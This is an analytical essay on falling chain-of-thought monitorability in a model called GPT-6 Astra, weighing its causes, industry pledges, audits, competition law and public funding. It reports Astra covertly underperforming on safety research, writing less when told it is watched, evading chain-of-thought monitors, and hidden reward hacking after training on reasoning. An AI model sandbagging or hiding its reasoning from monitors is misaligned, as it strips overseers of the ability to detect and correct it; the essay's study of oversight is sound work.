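OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, lists the fall in monitorability among the most important things to know about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's technical report, describes how OpenAI reran most of the evaluations from its 2025 study, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the chain of thought, and still scored significantly lower at most lengths when the monitor also saw the actions.

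Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly so, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needs. Much of the gap closed at longer lengths, so a developer could recover some of the loss by paying for more reasoning, as with earlier models. But in two of the test environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. In one of these, a set of health questions, the researchers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, and the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to that change.

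Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI regards this as a clear improvement in two environments, where Astra more often mentioned in its final answer what had influenced it. It attributes several of the other gains to quirks of the tests.

OpenAI also measured how much Astra can control its own chain of thought. The test pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it all in lowercase. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Long chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested Astra's control over its chain of thought and how much it can do without one.

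| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the chain of thought, OpenAI's test | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control over the chain of thought, AI Security Institute's test | – | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon for maths without a chain of thought, AI Security Institute's test | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. On competition maths, with no written reasoning, Astra's time horizon was more than eight times Sol's. The institute cautions that the figure may be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems during training. The institute had limited time and couldn't complete any tests of Astra working as an agent, and it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. Its researchers could generally understand Astra's raw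 reasoning, though it was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases.

Astra also did best in a separate independent test that Understanding AI cites. Its odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that Astra succeeded 8.6 times as often. For example, if Fable succeeded on 10% of tasks, its odds would be 1 to 9, and odds 8.6 times as high would give Astra a success rate of about 49%.

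OpenAI has no current plans to offer a version of Astra that doesn't reason in text. Astra's ability to reason without writing still matters in ordinary use, because it leaves a monitor nothing to read. But on maths problems that Astra could solve only with a chain of thought, OpenAI found that a monitor that saw everything always noticed the work. The loss of legibility is therefore mostly confined to tasks that Astra finds fairly easy, though the number of such tasks grows as models improve.

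OpenAI released Astra partly because it considered the model better aligned. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. Some of the improvement is probably real, because OpenAI says that many highly destructive actions are obvious without any reasoning text. Still, anyone who justifies lower monitorability by better alignment needs a measure of alignment that doesn't rely on the same monitors.

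### Where the loss came from

Only six months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covers the study behind that judgement, which tested more than 13 models. Models' control over their chain of thought ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most stayed below 10%. Reinforcement learning seemed to help, since it reduced control by more than a factor of ten.

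By contrast, Astra's control over its chain of thought rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the chain of thought in any significant way, and quite confident that architecture does not explain the extra control. It found that control rose along with the model's ability to work without a chain of thought.

*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI omits one possible cause, the text used for pretraining. This text may now include many examples of AI companies reading their models' reasoning, and a model that has learned about monitors may be better at tailoring its reasoning to them. This suspicion is reasonable but so far unconfirmed.

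OpenAI looked for causes more broadly in its November 2026 study, on which Pachocki was one of four senior advisers. The study linked greater control to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

For pretraining, the study uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if training raises that probability to one in six, its perplexity falls to 6. In the study, base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. One likely reason is that a lot of human writing states a problem and then immediately gives the answer, so a model has to work out the answer internally to predict it well.

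Some changes to architecture had the same effect. This doesn't contradict the system card, where OpenAI ruled out architecture as an explanation for control but not for the ability to work without writing. It fits less well with Pachocki's statement that monitoring would get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. After November, OpenAI itself included architecture among the reasons. The study's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much architecture contributes to the problem.

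Inc. Russia adds, in OpenAI's favour, that in some tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, so such control is a warning sign but doesn't prove concealment. The magazine also names the wish to save computing power as a cause, which may be its own inference from OpenAI's earlier finding that a small model that thinks for longer is easier to monitor but costs more to run.

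OpenAI later published the perplexity of its base models over several years. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. The timing fits the November study, because the ability to work without a chain of thought jumped in the same period. But Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text. A looped design might also lower perplexity, in which case the figures can't show whether the improvement came from better pretraining or the new architecture.

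### Pressure, by-product or deliberate trade

Competition reduced Astra's legibility only if it led OpenAI to do something it would not have done without rivals. A company with no rivals would also want to save money, so that motive alone doesn't show that competition was responsible. Suppose readability is worth 60 a year to OpenAI, and looping would destroy it but save 40 in running costs. Without rivals, OpenAI would not loop. If refusing to loop also lost it 50 in profit to cheaper competitors, looping would be worth 90, and OpenAI would loop because of competition. If looping saved 80 in running costs, OpenAI would loop with or without rivals.

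Customers' complaints about prices show that OpenAI had a motive, but nobody outside the company knows how much looping saves it, or which of these cases applies. Its other conduct that autumn suggests that it doesn't drop every precaution that puts it at a disadvantage. It added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost." It also published its perplexity figures, although Pachocki acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. We can't tell from either step what the company would have done about architecture if it had been alone in the market.

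The case for a by-product rests on the link between ability and control that OpenAI found in its own models. Comparisons between companies weaken it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the control test existed, still had more control over its chain of thought in October than any current model. Even weaker Gemini models had more than OpenAI's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already an old model when it came top in the March study. If control simply followed from capability, the newest models should lead, so something in how each company trains its models must matter as well. (Differences in the length of the reasoning may account for part of the pattern.)

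Companies compete mainly on capability, so if greater capability makes models harder to read, competition reduces legibility as a by-product, without any company choosing to. Persuading companies to give up looping would then do little good. They would have to slow down or pay to restore legibility.

Lost legibility may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar's extra training stage repaired models that had become harder to monitor. It also made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. OpenAI says it is working on training that encourages monitorability and investigating whether it can reverse the rise in control in future models. If such methods work on a frontier model and a company declines to use them, it can no longer claim that the loss is unavoidable.

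The explanation closest to OpenAI's own account of the looping is that the company deliberately gave up a limited amount of legibility. OpenAI says that it restricted the design to protect legibility, and it regards alignment as the main defence, with monitoring as an additional layer. But at least part of the loss seems to have been a surprise rather than a deliberate choice, because on the day of the release OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had so much control over its reasoning.

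It is also unclear how limited the trade is. OpenAI promised in the system card not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it did not say there what the limit is. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to an OpenAI finding relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Outsiders can't tell how close this came to the limit.

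Reduced legibility also harms OpenAI itself. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz reports that the company's researchers noticed the model doing worse work on safety research, usually without obviously deciding to in its chain of thought. A company that depends on AI systems for its own research therefore has a selfish reason to restore legibility, which gives some support to sceptics who think developers will maintain it unprompted.

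The rise in control looks like an unplanned result of training, but OpenAI chose looping, which may have added to what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Competition probably explains some of the hurry, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI would have built a more readable Astra without rivals.

OpenAI could answer part of this question by training two models on the same data, one with looping and one without, until they did equally well on ordinary tests, and then comparing how easy they are to monitor. If only the looped model were harder to monitor than earlier models, the architecture would be responsible. If both were, the cause would be capability or the data.

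Experiments on the models can't reveal why OpenAI chose the design, so answering that would require the company's internal records from the time. If staff estimated the loss of monitorability in advance and agreed how much to accept, the trade was deliberate. Competition was the cause if they rejected a more readable version because a rival would undercut it on price or reach the market first. If OpenAI also loops the models it uses only internally as heavily as Astra, pressure from customers can't be the whole reason, though the company might still be racing rivals in research.

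### Whether rivals follow

The most important prediction of the race argument is that, if looping gives OpenAI an advantage, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers will adopt it too, and will go further than they would have gone alone. Three months is a short time to see this happen, because changing architecture usually means training a new model from the start.

The evidence from Google concerns readability but not recurrent depth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusual control over its chain of thought came before Astra, so Google can't have been copying OpenAI. Nobody outside Google had a standard way to detect this control at the time, which suggests that a company's models can become less legible simply because nobody is measuring legibility.

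Google has since published an estimate of the harm caused by training directly on the chain of thought, which should discourage the practice. Cheng quotes the estimate from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, and it comes from a small training run that was not part of any product. During the run, signs of reward hacking rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without direct training on the chain of thought, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Any rival can use the result for free, so in this case competition did not stop a company from supplying a small public good.

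For Anthropic, at least, Claude Fable 5.1 provides a baseline. It came out just before Astra and was the second-best model at reasoning without a chain of thought, but it was far behind Astra. If a later Claude model closed that gap without improving much at anything else, it would be natural to suspect looping. Better pretraining could also narrow the gap, so the test scores alone wouldn't prove looping.

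Developers that release their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, are easier to check. Running such a model requires software that specifies how its layers connect, so anyone who downloads it could see any looping. With closed models, outsiders may have to wait for a leak, as they did with Astra. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has avoided looping.

Even if rivals adopt recurrent depth, they may not be reacting to OpenAI. Research teams have openly published looped models such as Huginn and Loopie, and several companies could decide independently that the method saves money. The strongest evidence of a race would be if a company that had avoided looping to keep its models readable adopted it after Astra. If rivals went through another full generation of models without looping, despite knowing that it works, the prediction would start to look wrong. For now the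 prediction is unconfirmed, and Google's results aren't evidence for or against it because they concern a different threat to legibility.

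## Can companies agree among themselves to keep models readable?

If each developer fears that its rivals will switch to less readable designs, they could all promise not to switch. Developers already share some norms, but by early December 2026 they had not announced a joint commitment to keep models readable.

### The norms so far

The multi-company paper of July 2025 came first. Korbak and colleagues included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, though they wrote for themselves and not for their employers. They asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. A developer that released a model with a less monitorable architecture would explain the decision in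 the model's system card. Korbak and colleagues did not ask for firm commitments, because they thought that training the chain of thought directly might one day make models much better aligned, and a rigid promise would rule that out.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended similar ideas as industry norms. "All else equal," developers should avoid training chains of thought to "look nice." They should also prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning, at least until interpretability tools offer as much insight. The Forum adds that other considerations may override these norms, so a company could choose a less readable design because it is cheaper and still claim to have followed the advice.

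Davies and Bearman ask developers for information and leave them free to choose their designs. Davies wrote the first version of the proposal with Oliver Guest for a workshop at a machine learning conference in July 2026. It called for outside access to raw chains of thought and four indicators. The November version also requires access to details of the architecture, because a model can keep its chain of thought and still come to rely on it less.

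| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial at all three |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, scored from 0 to 4 | Partial at all three |
| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning matches what the model computed, on several tests | Partial at all three |
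| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone | Full at all three |

Testing whether a model's reasoning is faithful takes several tests because reasoning can mislead in several ways. Adding a hint to a question tests whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it influences the answer. Altering the reasoning tests whether the answer depends on it. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning tests for hidden codes, since a drop in performance suggests that the exact words carried information a reader couldn't see.

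Davies and Bearman conclude from their audit that companies could feasibly report the full set. They are probably right, but the audit is better evidence that companies can report part of the set than that they can report all of it. A partial mark can mean that a company reported on only one type of task, or gave outsiders a summary instead of the raw text.

Disclosure could also make cooperation easier. Most leading developers seem to value monitorability, according to Davies and Bearman, but each may hesitate to preserve it without some assurance that its competitors will too. Astra is a discouraging example because OpenAI reported the model's lower monitorability, drew a lot of criticism for it, and released it anyway.

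### Have companies kept to the norms?

The publication Obsolete argues that AI companies largely respected an unwritten taboo against making models more capable but less understandable, until OpenAI broke it with Astra. Outsiders couldn't see most of the designs, so it is hard to know how well the taboo held. The written norms are loose enough that OpenAI can claim to have followed them, because Astra still needs a chain of thought for hard problems and OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. But the public first heard about the looping from a leak, which is not how Korbak and colleagues wanted people to learn of such decisions.

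A company can also break a norm by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during training. If a program that should grade only a model's answers also receives the reasoning, training can start to reward reasoning that looks good. In Google's small experiment, which trained a model this way deliberately, the share of hacks that the model didn't mention more than tripled. A brief accident might do much less harm, but whether a company keeps a promise not to train on the reasoning still depends on how well it checks its training code.

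Outsiders would have struggled to discover the accident because they don't have the training records. An agreement that punished every lapse equally would give companies a reason not to look for their own mistakes, or not to report them. An agreement would work better if it penalized accidents lightly when the company reports them and heavily when an auditor uncovers them.

### A standard that rivals can measure

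Companies have to agree on what to measure before they can check one another's promises. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders could verify. Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the choice of tests to developers, which lets the tests improve and makes them harder to game. But if two companies use different tests, neither can show the other that it has kept the same promise. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both report on faithfulness but measure it differently.

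Even a shared test could give misleading scores. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra wrote much less in its chain of thought when told that someone was reading it. A company's score could then depend on what information the model had about the test.

Companies could instead measure a model's design. Redwood Research wants developers to report each model's opaque serial depth, the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. Looping raises the figure, and the model can't change it by behaving well. The measure wouldn't show whether a model had learned to do more with the same number of layers, so companies would still need to test behaviour.

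On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed a different kind of standard, in which companies would agree on limits to how powerful their models become (Do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

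Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures in log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. A model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37% at 0.99 and about 50% at 0.7.

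Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their models score 0.8 and about 0.63 per token. If companies had to stop training when the loss fell below 0.7, only the second would have to stop, even though the models are equally good. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

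The test material is another obstacle. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so rivals couldn't run the same test without seeing that code, and they could then train on it. A neutral body would have to hold the test material and run the test for everyone.

Perplexity also measures a model's capability rather than its readability, so a company could stay within the limit with a completely opaque model. Pachocki's proposal would give researchers more time to work on monitoring, but companies would have to promise separately to keep their present models legible.

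### Catching a secret change

If a company gave up written reasoning entirely, testers with access to the raw text would notice at once. Looping is easier to hide because the model keeps writing.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to give four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, deeper access to its models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Source code would show whether a model sends information through the same layers more than once. The assessor would also have to confirm that the released product uses this code, perhaps by checking that both give the same answers.

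The agreements have limits. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will assess, among other claims, the claim that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

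Even small restrictions on evaluators can weaken a test. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process raw reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. But companies do have secrets to protect. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural information with evaluators when it is highly relevant to risk, but warns that such information could easily leak.

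Arms control has the same difficulty. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. AI companies might similarly agree to publish scores but leave out architecture, where effective checks would expose the most valuable secrets.

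### A pledge that binds only when every rival signs

In the basic five-firm example, a readable model costs its developer 100 a year. The developer gets back 60 from its own readable model and 15 from each rival's. The first firm to make its model readable loses 40 a year until others follow.

A conditional pledge removes this risk. Each firm promises to keep its models readable, but only once all four named rivals have signed the same promise. If any rival refuses, the pledge never takes effect, so the firm loses nothing by signing. If all four rivals have signed, the firm's signature brings the pledge into force and leaves it 20 ahead. Without that signature, no firm makes its model readable and none gains anything, so the firm can't stay out and benefit from its rivals' efforts. This reasoning also holds when readable models lose customers to unreadable ones, because those losses cancel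 if all five firms take part.

Firms are still tempted to cheat after the pledge takes effect. A firm that secretly stops making its model readable gains 40, or 90 if it also wins customers from the others. One remedy is for each firm to deposit a bond, which it loses if an auditor catches it cheating. Mengesha suggests bonds for a related scheme, in which organisations file plans for responding to AI emergencies and forfeit money if they fail to act on them. The bond can be smaller when auditors are more likely to catch cheating. If an auditor has a one-in-four chance of catching a secret change, the bond has to exceed 160, or 360 where cheating wins customers. If the chance is 90%, a bond of slightly more than 100 is enough even in the second case.

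Requiring every signature also gives each firm a veto. Suppose readability costs one firm 150 instead of 100. It would lose 30 by joining, so it refuses and the pledge fails. The other four firms, which would gain 20 each, could cover that loss and still come out ahead. But such payments would give a firm with ordinary costs a reason to claim that its costs are high.

If four signatures were enough for the pledge to take effect, no single firm could block it. But each firm would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign, since it would get 60 from its rivals' readable models without having to keep its own readable. Where unreadable models win customers, each of the four signatories would lose 7.5, so no firm would want to be the fourth to sign.

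Companies have already tried something like a matching pledge, though OpenAI apparently hasn't fully kept its side. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman followed its example by promising that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's November agreements but says they fall short of what Altman promised.

OpenAI's safety framework, as 80,000 Hours explains, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Mengesha describes a similar idea in an Anthropic proposal. The threat that everyone will relax their safeguards can discourage any firm from doing so first, but only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. If they are guessing, a false rumour could lead them to relax their safeguards too.

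### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety department. All three had co-written the July 2025 paper while working elsewhere, Korbak and Wang at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Balesni says that they were pressing OpenAI for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability, and that this work meant talking to outside organisations every day.

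The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about the loss of monitorability. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.

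According to Understanding AI, Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access to it for recruiting and did not remove the access when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by mistake, and says she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but didn't say what it was. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for doing so.

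The day before, the three had published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied leaking Astra's architecture to *The Information*, and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises about outside auditors, and argued that companies should not make models any harder to monitor while still relying on monitoring for safety. In reply, OpenAI agreed that monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI."

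Outsiders can't tell from these statements why OpenAI dismissed them. Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break a rule about information while doing work their employer asked for. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but METR was among the assessors that signed agreements in November. That month OpenAI also published the study in which Pachocki and colleagues say they expect models to become harder to monitor. Korbak is listed as a co-author for work he did at the company. So OpenAI has publicly accepted much of his warning.

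The dispute matters for any future agreement because staff have to negotiate such agreements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an observer who says the three were central to efforts to create a shared monitorability standard. Such work involves discussing unreleased models with people outside the company, and staff who don't know exactly what they may disclose are safest saying very little. A company that wants an agreement could give its negotiators written permission that specifies what they may disclose.

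### Competition law

Competition law also limits what rival companies can agree to. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. An agreement meant to improve safety can still be illegal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work.

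Two European decisions show that the legality of an agreement between competitors can depend on its details. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop making their least energy-efficient models, partly because lower pollution would benefit society. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

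A pledge to keep models readable resembles the washing-machine agreement, because companies would give up products that impose risks on other people. But it could limit technical progress and raise prices, so a regulator would probably ask whether a milder agreement could achieve the same thing. Publishing scores from a common test would carry the least legal risk, since each company could still choose its own design. A joint ban on certain architectures or a joint adoption of Pachocki's limits would be riskier, because companies would be agreeing to hold back better products.

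If companies check an agreement by showing one another their future designs, they may also learn enough to compete less vigorously. They could avoid this by giving the details to an independent auditor, who tells the others only whether each company has complied. Paying a reluctant rival to join, as in the five-firm example, could look suspicious even if the purpose was safety. Government encouragement doesn't by itself make an agreement legal.

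### The companies left outside

A pact can survive a few outsiders. Suppose all five firms have signed and unreadable competitors enter the market. As before, each readable firm loses 50 in profit, which is split equally among all its rivals. With one outsider, each member still gains 10 overall, and with two, about 3. With three, each member loses slightly more than 1, so the pact is no longer worthwhile. Fewer outsiders would be enough to break the pact if they were especially good at attracting customers.

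Even a pact that pays for its members gives much weaker protection if a single outsider's model could cause a catastrophe alone.

The broadest joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). All are American, so Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are outside it. The Accord is voluntary and concerns oversight of advanced AI in general.

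Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also talked about an industry body to test models before release, according to a report cited in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could help companies keep their promise under the Accord to develop safety standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. But The Vanguard USA found no mention of any other developer agreeing to Pachocki's limits, either in his post or in an early news report on it.

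Models may become less legible before these discussions conclude. On 2 December the UK's AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports test results showing that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The next day, the Accord's signatories met US officials and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and the White House's account of the meeting doesn't mention chains of thought. The companies could still include readability in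 the standards they are writing, so that the auditors could check for it.

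## Can public money close the gap?

Governments could pay for legibility instead of waiting for companies to agree on it. They could fund better methods for reading models, or pay a company to keep a particular model readable. Bob's streetlight shows the difference. It costs 150 and is worth 100 to him, so he doesn't buy it. If the government gave him 60 towards it, he would. If government-funded research lowered the price to 90, he would buy the light without a subsidy, but at 120 he still wouldn't.

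Research grants suit methods because a funder pays for a method only once and anyone can use it after it is published. But a new method changes a company's decision only if it makes readability much cheaper. In the basic five-firm example, it would have to cut the cost of a readable model by more than 40 to change any firm's decision. A cut of 30 would change none, though it would lower the subsidy needed from just over 40 to just over 10.

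It is unclear how often interpretability research lowers costs in this way. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the research should make oversight cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing a model's deployment, but concedes that many lines of work have not yet shown practical benefits. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues found that the field had produced few tools that developers use to make their most advanced systems safer.

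Better interpretability tools could give companies an excuse to adopt less readable designs. The Frontier Model Forum's norm on architectures stops applying once these tools offer as much insight as a chain of thought, so a company that wants such a design has an incentive to say the tools are good enough.

### What governments have funded

In its memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, asks Congress to support interpretability with grants, prizes, tax credits and purchase commitments. It names no sums. Under its proposal, the government would make interpretability a priority in its national AI research plan, the White House budget office would tell agencies to follow the plan, and the agencies would then ask Congress for funds.

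The budget office did not give that instruction for the 2028 budget. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), which sets out the White House science and budget offices' research priorities for that year, discusses AI at length but never mentions interpretability.

A second proposal concerns access. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, asked for sustained funding for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), along with dedicated computing power for interpretability research and a federal working group on standards. NDIF lets researchers run their own code inside the secure system that holds a model. They can inspect and alter the model's computations, but they can't copy its parameters. Bau and colleagues complained that research on reasoning models had concentrated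 on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no such access. (Bau directs NDIF and McGrath co-founded the interpretability company Goodfire, so both had an interest in the outcome.)

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for NDIF in 2024. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, showed about $6.2 million in commitments by October 2025. The money pays for the platform, but researchers can use it to study a proprietary model only if the company that owns the model agrees.

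The largest US programme came out of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under the plan, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead work on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with help from NSF and the government's AI standards centre. The reason, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. Raj Korpan, writing in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, objected that the administration was giving these duties to NSF while gutting it.

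DARPA launched the resulting programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's guide for universities, argues that private industry underfunds the problems it covers because they have no immediate commercial payoff, an argument similar to the one about legibility. One problem is to establish which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, so that an operator can predict what the model will do under stress. Another is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of actions, without access to the model's internals.

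AI Forge is a $40 million programme, according to a Department of War announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* capped first-round projects at 12 months and $1.5 million, excluding computing power, and asked researchers to release their results under open-source licences. If every project cost the maximum, $40 million would pay for 26, only some of them on interpretability. In late August, the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals' later page, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists a second set of research challenges and gives 23 October as the date for the next schedule, but mentions no awards.

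Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The project started with about £15 million for many kinds of alignment research, including interpretability. Like the American programmes, it funds research but doesn't pay developers to keep their models readable.

### Paying companies to keep models readable

The most direct payment is a yearly subsidy for each readable model. It works if it exceeds the developer's net loss, which is 40 in the basic five-firm example and 90 if readable models lose customers. An agency would have to set a pass mark and test how easily monitors can read each model, using tasks the developer hasn't seen.

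A developer could collect this subsidy by keeping a small readable model on sale while doing most of its business with an unreadable one. The agency could prevent that by paying according to how much work each model does, including work inside the company. It would be harder to stop a developer from training a model to reason more openly whenever it recognises a test. Astra's reasoning already changes when the model is told that someone is reading it.

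Audits would help, and the penalty for faking can include repaying the subsidy. If auditors catch a faker one time in four, the total penalty has to exceed 160, just as the bond must in a pledge between companies. A developer who has to repay a subsidy of 41 would therefore also need to face a fine of about 120.

A tax credit could reward research instead. The Federation of American Scientists suggests credits for companies that do interpretability research or invest in it. The tax office would only need to measure what a company spent, which is much easier than measuring readability, but spending is a poor measure of results. An engineer who studies a model's layers to find out which ones it can skip is doing interpretability research, and the result may be a faster model that nobody can read. The existing US research credit already covers a lot of AI development without favouring legibility.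 Credits also do little for a company that owes no tax because it makes a loss, unless the government pays the credit in cash.

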